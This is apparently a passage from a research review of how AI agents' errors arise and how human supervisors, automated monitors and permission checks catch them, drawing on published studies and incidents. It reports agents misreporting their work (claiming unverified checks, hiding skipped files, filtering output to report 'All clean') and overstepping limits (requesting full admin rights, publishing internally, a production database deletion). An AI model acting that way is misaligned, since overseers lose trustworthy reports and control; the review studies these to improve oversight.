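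| Faulty handover between agents | 8% | Acquisition, for the agent that received it |
| Fault in a tool or its interface | 7% | Acquisition or action implementation |
| Defective instructions | 4% | None |
| Fault in an outside system | 1% | Depends on the fault |

Acquisition may be a bigger source of failure than action selection, even though wrong decisions account for 40 runs and fabrications and misread observations account for 35, if all of those count as acquisition errors. The tasks were mostly research questions, and in 92 runs no action touched a shared or outside system. Many of the wrong decisions were therefore probably about how to work something out, when to stop or what to look up. Deciding what to look up is part of acquisition, and reclassifying three wrong decisions that way would put acquisition ahead.

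Some fabrications also belong to other stages. An agent that falsely claims to have verified an answer has invented a check rather than source data. Other agents passed made-up placeholders to a tool, such as the file path "path_to_local_copy", which is closer to an error in carrying out an action. Wang and colleagues found the kind of fault hardest to label and expect that human annotators would change some labels. The percentages are therefore too uncertain to rank the stages.

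The systems are also older than the agents people use now. In one of them, a manager agent assembled a team of agents with expert job titles. In a fifth of that system's failed runs, the team received a garbled version of the task, or a different task, at the start. Newer agents may make fewer such errors, which would change the proportions.

### How long the errors lasted

Misread observations took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, compared with 6 for wrong decisions and 5 for fabrications. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents usually accept and report a fabricated fact within a few turns but carry a misread observation through more of the run. The delay for misreadings would be consistent with the concern that acquisition errors stay hidden for longer. However, many fabrications are also acquisition errors, and fabrications surfaced soonest of the three.

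Fabrications may have surfaced quickly only because most of them occurred in short runs. Of the 25 fabrications, 23 occurred in the system with the manager agent, where runs were short and errors of all kinds took a median of 5 steps to surface. In Magentic-One, the other system in the Who&When collection, runs were much longer and the median was 18 steps. The median for misread observations is also unreliable because there were only ten of them.

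In this study, an error "surfaced" when the system gave its wrong final answer or the run ended. The figures therefore measure how long an error persisted in the run. A supervisor following the run might have noticed the error sooner, or might have accepted the final answer and never noticed it.

### Evidence that the agents did not use

In 68 of the 95 runs (72 per cent), the trace contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88 per cent of those runs, no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on regardless. One agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

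According to the argument about the chain from world to action, an agent that reads the wrong file and reasons soundly from it should leave a consistent trace. Most of these traces were inconsistent, which helps supervisors. But the prediction was about missing or superseded files. When an agent misreads a page, the page stays in the trace and contradicts the agent's account of it. Wang and colleagues don't report how often each kind of fault came with contradicting evidence, so we can't tell from their figures whether wrong decisions left more contradicting evidence than acquisition errors did.

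In the other 27 runs, nothing in the trace contradicted the error, though a supervisor reading it might still have noticed that a claim had no source.

Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the underlying error. A typical response was a new plan based on the same false belief. This result overstates how often agents fail to correct errors, because the sample included only failed runs. Runs in which an agent noticed and corrected a false belief would mostly have succeeded and so been excluded.

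Agents also fail to use available information in commercial work. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks in which agents at Amazon ran experiments to improve book recommendations. The agents' instructions listed training for 100 passes through the data as a failed approach that they should not test again, but an agent tested it at least six times. In another case, eleven experiments in a row failed before a person intervened. Most of these failures were timeouts, which are easy to detect, so even an obvious failure can continue for some time if nobody is watching.

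An agent may also leave out evidence and conceal the gap. Smyth and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, asked coding agents to review sets of files. The agents skipped some files in 68 per cent of runs, and in 80 per cent of those runs they claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't disclose the gap. A supervisor could catch this acquisition error by comparing the list of files with the record of which ones the agent opened, but not by reading the agent's summary.

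### Coding agents and their false premises

A larger study of coding agents, *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives a clearer picture of timing. It examined 1,794 runs in which agents did tasks through a command line. The runs combined seven models with three kinds of harness, and 1,184 runs failed. Claude drafted the labels, and two people checked each failed run and decided the final labels.

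Failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16. The median run reached the point from which no agent recovered one step after the decisive error, although 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. A supervisor who waited for a visible sign would often have been too late to save the run.

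In one run, an agent tried to enter a project's folder. The command failed without any message, so the agent assumed it had worked. It built a whole website in the wrong folder, and the first error message appeared 21 steps after the mistake. This was a silent acquisition error, because the agent misjudged where it was and did not check.

Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors by cause. The largest group was false premises (30.7 per cent), in which the agent acted on an assumption it had not verified. Smaller groups were misreading output (4.4 per cent) and acting before a basic check (3.7 per cent). These three groups mostly resemble acquisition or analysis errors and together account for about 39 per cent of failures. Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement (14.9 per cent) was the closest to making a wrong choice with adequate information. Much of the remainder came from gaps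 in the agent's knowledge, which don't belong to any one stage.

This ranking is the reverse of the one Wang and colleagues found, and differences in labelling may explain much of the disagreement. When an agent settles on a plan without checking an assumption, one annotator may record a wrong decision and another a false premise. Even Zhao and colleagues' example of a false premise is hard to classify. An agent received a message that a program for running commands with administrator rights was not installed. It wrongly concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder, and put the folder in the wrong place. The error belongs to information analysis because the agent had read the message correctly.

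The study shows how well an automated monitor caught different kinds of error, but it has no figures for how long each kind stayed hidden. The monitor, another Claude model, read the first part of a run and judged whether the run was already beyond recovery. The table shows the percentage of unrecoverable runs that it caught.

| Cause of the failure | Monitor knew only the task's name | Monitor also knew its requirements |
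|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the environment | 38 | 42 |
| False premise | 15 | 32 |
| Gap in capability | 12 | 30 |
| Ignored requirement | 3 | 22 |

Knowing the requirements helped the monitor most with errors that violated them, as we would expect if catching a wrong choice means comparing it with the goal. But the monitor caught false premises more often than ignored requirements, which counts against the view that early-stage errors are always harder to find in a trace. The comparison is loose because the errors occurred in different tasks and nobody matched them for difficulty. Many false premises also eventually produce an error message, which makes them easier to catch.

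In 26 per cent of the failed runs in this study, the agent claimed success and backed the claim with false evidence. Most of this fabrication (84 per cent) began at or after the point from which the run never recovered. In the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, by contrast, fabrication was the origin of the failure in 26 per cent of cases (the matching percentages are a coincidence). An invented ticket price at the start of a run is an acquisition error, while an invented test result at the end hides a failure that has already happened. A supervisor who reads only the last few steps is most likely to be misled by the second kind of fabrication.

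### Errors that agents fix and errors that people report

Studies of failed runs leave out the errors that agents correct in time. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,403 errors from 1,259 successful and failed runs on computer and web tasks. Agents recovered from 725 of these errors without help. The median recovery took two steps on computer tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78.

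In one web task, an agent looking for flights clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that. A supervisor who interrupted at every error of this kind would waste a lot of time. But if an agent never opens a contract it needs to read, nothing on the screen prompts it to go back.

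Duan and colleagues report that after an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76 per cent of later errors of the same type and 47.5 per cent of later errors of a different type. This might mean that agents learn from their recoveries, or that some types of error are easier to recover from. The paper gives no recovery rates by type of error or by stage. Annotators could count only the errors they recognised in the recorded runs, so errors that left no sign of a problem are likely to be missing.

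*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. It counted a problem only if the developer corrected the agent or objected to something it did, so it leaves out errors that developers never raised. It found 16,118 problems, some with more than one label. The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38 per cent of them, misreported its own work in 23 per cent and misdiagnosed the project in 12 per cent.

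Wrong diagnosis is the category closest to an early-stage error. Its most common cause was that the agent acted before gathering enough information about the project. The category's low share might mean that such errors are rare, or that developers often miss them. Developers can easily tell when the agent breaks an instruction they gave, but they may not realise that it has misunderstood how two files fit together. Since the study includes only errors that developers noticed, it can't show which explanation is right.

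Among the problems with a visible resolution, 91 per cent were resolved only after the developer objected, and the agent fixed only 3 per cent by itself. This low rate is compatible with the 725 recoveries out of 1,403 because the two studies sample different errors, and developers rarely complain about a mistake that the agent has already fixed.

### Wrong values that raise no alarm

Researchers can seldom use recorded failures to separate the stage at which an error occurred from how visible it was. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) kept the stage roughly constant by introducing every fault into the tools that six models used. Some tools returned an error message, while others returned a correctly formatted result with the wrong content, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 per cent or a list with an item missing.

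The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of runs with an error message and 58.8 per cent of runs with a plausible wrong value. They reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of comparable runs where nothing was wrong, so some of the apparent detections may have been false alarms. Timeouts and wrong values occurred at the same median step, so timing probably does not explain the gap between them. A gap this large within one stage could easily hide a difference between stages or be mistaken for one.

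Kraishan also instructed two models to check briefly whether each result was as expected, but they still noticed wrong values about 60 per cent of the time. Models that reasoned at length before answering noticed faults less often than their ordinary counterparts, by about 9 percentage points, though they changed course more often.

Some of the wrong values contained a clue that they were wrong, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold. In some runs, the agent explained the inconsistency away in its report to the user, so a supervisor who read only the report would have missed the clue. Because the wrong values mostly changed what the agent reported, they made little difference to the final state of the simulated systems, and checking what the agent did would not have revealed them.

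### Leaving things out because nobody asked

An agent can also have the right information and fail to pass it on. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 descriptions of medical scans. Each mentioned a lung nodule (a small growth) and a separate life-threatening problem, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four models reported nearly all the dangerous findings when asked for everything clinically significant, but far fewer when asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule: 8 per cent for GPT-4o, 9 per cent for GPT-4o mini, 48 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 53 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

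The models had understood the scans. The two OpenAI models completed the nodule assessment in about nine cases out of ten, but left out the dangerous finding in about eight out of ten. The effect also varied between stronger models. Claude Opus 4.8 reported 83 to 96 per cent of the dangerous findings even when given a narrow task, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reported at most 9 per cent. GPT-5 reported none, although few of its answers to the ordinary narrow request were usable.

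These omissions happen after acquisition, because the model had already seen the finding, but they affect the report's recipient in the same way as missing source data. If the manager in the licence task asks an agent only for the price increase, the agent may leave out a note that a newer contract exists, even if it has read the note. An agent that delegates a narrow question to another agent runs the same risk.

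Shin tested a second check by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original descriptions of 24 cases, along with GPT-4o mini's narrow reports on them, and asking it to flag any critical finding that a report had omitted. The narrow reports had omitted all 24 dangerous findings, and the second check restored every one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the stronger model, but GPT-4o mini had reported nearly everything when asked an open question, so the wording of the request probably mattered more than the change of model.

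The check also raised a false alert in 3 of 24 cases that had no dangerous finding. At that rate, if 10 of 1,000 reports left out something critical, a supervisor would receive about 134 alerts, 10 of them real. Reviewing that many alerts may be worthwhile in a hospital, but people could soon start ignoring them.

Shin is the study's only author, the cases were artificial, and language models did nearly all the scoring. The check also had access to the full source, which a second check on an agent's trace may lack.

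### Which controls might have caught the errors

Wang and colleagues asked which kinds of safeguard would have addressed each error in their 95 failed runs. Claude judged this from the traces, and nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place.

An independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored would have helped in the most runs, 74 per cent. Checking beliefs against the environment before acting would have helped in 43 per cent, and recording where each fact came from (provenance) in 38 per cent. Claude named provenance the most direct safeguard more often than any other. Most of the cases where it did so were fabrications, which a rule against storing claims without a source would have blocked.

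In the licence task, provenance would help only if the record included the contract's date and version. An independent judge could notice the newer file only if the search had returned it. The judge's 74 per cent is therefore a reasonable estimate only for errors that leave evidence in the trace.

Claude judged that human review could have caught 33 per cent of the errors and was not the most direct safeguard for any of them. The runs had no human reviewers, so this figure is a language model's opinion of what reviewers could have done, not a human detection rate. A person could read the same ignored evidence as the independent judge, so the lower figure for human review probably reflects assumptions in the annotation rules about what a reviewer would see.

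### What a supervisor could have found

Contradictions are easier to find after a run has failed than while it is under way. The annotators knew that each run had failed and could read all of it. A supervisor doesn't know which runs are bad, and people missed many errors even in experiments where they had the full trace.

The 72 per cent figure also needs a comparison with successful runs, which Wang and colleagues didn't examine. Suppose that 5 per cent of runs fail. If half of the successful runs also contain something that seems to contradict the agent, a run with such a contradiction has only about a 7 per cent chance of having failed, so finding one might barely help a reviewer identify failures. If only 5 per cent of successful runs contain one, the chance is about 43 per cent.

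Zhao and colleagues do compare error signals in successful and failed runs. Signals appeared in 74 per cent of successful runs and 72 per cent of failed ones, so their presence barely helps a supervisor predict whether a run will fail. Whether the agent responded was more informative. Agents responded to at least one signal in 92 per cent of successful runs, but did so before the point of no recovery in only 37 per cent of failed runs. Failing to respond was therefore about eight times as common in failed runs (63 per cent against 8), though the true difference may be smaller because agents in those runs had less time to respond before the cut-off. Still, a display that highlighted warnings the agent had ignored would probably be more useful than one that highlighted every warning.

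Even someone who knows that a run failed may have trouble finding the cause. While annotating the Magentic-One runs, Wang and colleagues noticed that in many of them the model provider's content filter blocked a request, the agent in charge crashed, and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A text search found 25 such answers among 58 runs. In 21 of them, the human annotators of the original collection had blamed an agent other than the one that crashed. Those agents may have made earlier mistakes, but the annotators had no label for an answer that came from the harness.

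## Field studies and incidents with people in charge of agents

Most of the failed runs in those collections had no supervisor. Some researchers have instead observed or interviewed people who use agents at work, and Anthropic has published figures on how its customers supervise Claude Code. This evidence comes mainly from programmers, and it rarely includes detection rates because outside an experiment nobody knows how many errors there were.

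### A laboratory that reads its agents' traces

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code do ordinary research tasks. The team writes a task, runs an agent on it without watching it work, and examines the output and the trace afterwards.

For one task, researchers had filmed fruit flies while a small light turned on and off, and the agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and with it off. The laboratory averages each fly's speed first and then averages across the flies. The agent instead used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the allowed margin and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed the trace.

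The agent selected the wrong source data, so this was an acquisition error, although one could also call it a faulty analysis. Unlike the error in the superseded contract case, this one left evidence in the trace. But a reader had to know the laboratory's method to notice the missing step, and someone who checked only the final figure would have found nothing wrong. With different flies, the same shortcut could have produced a wrong result.

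Ryo, the project's lead researcher, had a quicker check for another task, in which the agent labelled each moment of a fly's leg movement as planted or swinging. The agent worked from the position of each leg tip in each video frame. Ryo plotted the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite phase because a walking fly alternates its legs. If they didn't, something had gone wrong before the labelling started. The check worked because Ryo's knowledge of how flies walk didn't depend on anything the agent read.

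A smaller error may not be visible in the same plot. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between the two can shift every label by one frame. The program still runs without an error message, and the plot looks plausible. Passi and Singh don't report how many such errors occurred or how many the team missed.

This team had unusual advantages. Its job was to find agents' failures, it had reference answers, and its members knew the correct method. A scientist using the same agent for new research would have no reference answer and might never open the trace. Traces also take a long time to read. In one example from Passi and Singh, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling more than 7,000 words, to answer a question about US presidents' birthplaces.

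The team also argued about how much of the method to put in the prompt. A detailed prompt could have told the agent to average each fly first. But Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that it would do the scientific thinking for the agent, so a pass would reveal little about the agent's ability. This matters more in a test than for someone who just wants the right answer. In everyday work, the problem is the effort of writing the prompt, since a user who has to spell out every step may as well do the analysis.

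### What developers check

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched their agents at work. They mostly reviewed the results afterwards, and they had found four ways to save time:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done.
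- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well.

One developer said, "I just look at the plan", and didn't care what the agent did in between. Park and colleagues likewise found that developers concentrated on planning so that they would have less to supervise later. Some asked several agents for help with a plan and used the agents' disagreements to find weak assumptions.

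Checking the plan is a good way to catch a misunderstood goal or a poor approach before the agent acts on it. It can catch an acquisition error only if the agent made it before proposing the plan. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent can read files before it proposes a plan, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. A plan for the licence task might therefore name the 2023 contract, and an attentive manager could object. If the agent opens the wrong file later, the error won't appear in the plan.

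Tests provide evidence beyond the agent's own account, but several developers pointed out that this depends on how good the tests are. If an agent misunderstands a requirement and writes the tests itself, the code can pass and still be wrong. Skimming has similar limits, but one developer's spot checks included looking for important files that the agent had left out of its analysis. Of the quoted habits, this comes closest to looking for an acquisition error.

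Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is the riskiest habit for acquisition errors, because supervisors can often spot a wrong record only from their own knowledge. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and judged that the lines "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and was reassured when they agreed, but the agents could agree and still be wrong if both had read the same outdated file. By contrast, one developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would expect them to know exactly how the code worked.

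These heavy users were describing their own habits on fairly small tasks, and the interviews can't show how many errors got through. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjustable oversight for coding agents, includes a survey of 21 other experienced users. Thirteen were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review, and nine about outdated or incorrect context. The two concerns overlap, since outdated context can cause a subtle bug.

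### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

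Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. People therefore catch some gaps in an agent's information while it works, at least when they know the missing fact themselves. But this category also includes other mistakes, Claude classified the reasons, and the data don't include gaps that users never noticed.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. This helps when the agent can tell that it is missing something, but an agent that has found a contract from the right vendor has no obvious reason to ask for another.

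Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests for permission to act but rejected 39 per cent of plans. Neither figure measures how many errors people catch, because most requests are harmless and users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds. Anthropic also commissioned a test that comes closer to measuring this, in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, which fits the laboratory findings on complacency.

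The dangerous command was in the request that the testers had to approve, so wrong actions are evidently not always easy to catch. In the invented example of 1,000 agent runs, bad choices become harder to catch than bad records once supervisors catch fewer than 18 per cent of the bad choices, and these testers caught a smaller share than that. However, the example assumed that supervisors open the source data in 20 per cent of runs, and people who approve commands by reflex probably open it less often. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose.

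In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these approval requests with an automated check for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The check blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that this is better than constant approvals but points out that 11 per cent still got through.

The check screens for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic also scans what the agent reads for malicious instructions, but not for outdated facts. A cancellation based on the 2023 contract could well pass, because the manager told the agent to cancel after a large price rise.

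### Human review in automated workflows

Someone using Claude Code can watch it work, but a workflow on an automation platform such as n8n can run by itself, and a person may see it only if the designer has added a step for them. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* traced the routes from a model's output to an external action, such as sending an email, in 6,003 public n8n workflows.

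| Route from the model's output to an external action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one route passes through a human approval | 167 | 2.8% |
| Software checks or branching, but no human approval | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| No check on the way | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| No route to an external action found | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| No model step that the study could trace | 372 | 6.2% |

In 4,268 workflows, a model's output could reach an external action. Only 167 of these (3.9 per cent) included a human approval step before the action, even though a mistake at that point can do immediate damage.

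The study can't show whether designers guard actions more often than inputs, because it looked only at workflow steps after the model. It didn't count cases where a person checked the documents before they reached the model. The workflows are also public templates, which companies may change before they use them.

According to Anthropic's newer documentation, Claude Code's manual mode still lets the agent read any file in its working folder without asking. The agent needs permission to read files outside that folder. This rule limits which files the agent may read but doesn't ensure that it reads the right ones.

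Error-handling settings appeared in 1,829 n8n workflows, though the study could link them to a model's output in only 684. The most common settings made a workflow continue after an error, try again, or produce an output even when data was missing. A correctly formatted invoice record with the wrong amount would not trigger any of these settings.

One template in the study processes invoices that people upload to Slack. Text-recognition software converts each invoice to text, and a Claude model extracts details such as the vendor and the amount due. Further steps repair the format, check for duplicates and compare the result with a database. If the result is ambiguous, a person decides whether to mark the invoice as paid, mark it as unpaid or archive it. But the automatic checks don't fully compare the extracted details with the original invoice. If the text recognition dropped a digit and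 the record otherwise looked normal, the invoice might never reach a person for review.

### Incidents that began with wrong information

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) collected cases from real programming sessions in which a user challenged an agent's report and the agent admitted that the report was wrong or unsupported.

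In one case, an agent added four files to a to-do list and reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14. The files were all there, but the agent had miscounted them, so the error arose in reading or analysing the list. The user noticed after the report, and didn't need to open any source data to become suspicious, because adding four items to six could not make 14. The agent then recounted and corrected the project's records.

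A second case is more like that of the superseded contract. An agent sent off a fix for a live service and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy". The health result was real but came from an older version. After the user challenged the report, checks showed that the old version was still running and the new one had not started. This was an acquisition error, because the agent treated a reading from one version as evidence about another. The trace contained a clue, since the result named the version it came from.

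In a third case, the agent itself removed the evidence. It ran a program that checks code for errors but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The one remaining line gave the number of files checked and showed that the program had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. A supervisor who read the filtered output would have seen a real result from the right program and nothing that contradicted the agent's report.

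Users in these cases were working with the agent and could question it directly. Someone who receives a finished document may be less able to notice an error. Deloitte's report for the Australian government contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. This was also an acquisition error, but an outside researcher exposed it after publication.

### Incidents that began with a wrong action

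Anthropic describes three actions that its automated check blocked inside the company. In the clearest case, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. This was an action-selection error, because the request specified the access needed. The check compared the role with the request and blocked the action before the agent created the access.

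In another case, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The agent had detected the failure but chose a bad alternative. The check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

The third incident is harder to classify. During a long session, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. It is unclear from Anthropic's brief account whether the agent ignored the jobs or wrongly believed that nobody needed them, so the dangerous action could have started with an acquisition error.

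A case from Yang and colleagues has the same ambiguity. An agent combined two sets of code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The user objected because the pull request, the page where developers review a proposed change, still showed conflicts. A second upload didn't help, and the agent eventually found that it had sent the work to the project's main repository instead of the contributor's own copy.

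The agent uploaded to the wrong place, apparently without having established which copy the pull request used. The mistake may therefore have begun when it failed to look up that information. An investigator who stopped at the first visible mistake would record only an error in action implementation.

### Why incident collections undercount acquisition errors

Incident collections include only errors that somebody noticed. When Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, the missing data made the error hard to overlook. An invented quotation can remain in a report until a reader looks it up, and a reader who looks up a correct quotation from an outdated contract may still not notice that the contract is outdated.

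If two kinds of error are equally common and people report every error they notice, the kind they notice more often will appear more often in a collection of reports. In the invented example, supervisors caught 18 per cent of acquisition errors and 60 per cent of action-selection errors. If there were 100 errors of each kind, the collection would contain 18 acquisition errors and 60 action-selection errors, making action-selection errors appear more than three times as common.

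It is hard to tell how much this distorts real collections, because they omit errors that nobody noticed. Tang and colleagues, for example, counted a problem in a coding session only if the developer visibly corrected it.

Tang and colleagues also warn that developers object to some kinds of problem but fix others, such as small coding errors, without comment. Their collection therefore misses some errors that people noticed, and these are not necessarily acquisition errors.

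Random sampling avoids part of the problem because it doesn't depend on users complaining. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from randomly chosen sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37 per cent). But they judged each claim against the agent's own records, so if an agent read the 2023 contract and accurately reported its 20 per cent increase, that claim would count as faithful. This method can find errors that users missed, but it can't find an error if everything in the agent's records is consistent with it.

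Researchers' definitions of harm can also exclude acquisition errors. Anthropic compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a scale from 0 for a fully reversible local action to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. The scale rates the agent's actions, so it probably wouldn't capture harm caused by a manager who copied a wrong figure from an agent's summary into a budget.

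Other biases have the opposite effect. Approval steps and automated checks stop some wrong actions before they become incidents, and companies may never publish those cases. Invented references may also be over-represented among the acquisition errors that become public, because an outsider can discover with one search that a source doesn't exist, while some outdated files can be recognised only by an insider.

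Passi and Singh recommend that organisations define incidents broadly enough to include wrong methods, results that others can't reproduce, and outputs that weaken the evidence for a claim. To find such errors, somebody has to look before anything visibly goes wrong. In the licence task, the company could pick a few renewals at random each quarter and ask an employee to find the current contract without seeing which file the agent had used. Comparing the two files would reveal whether the agent had used a superseded contract, even if the trace was consistent and nobody had complained.
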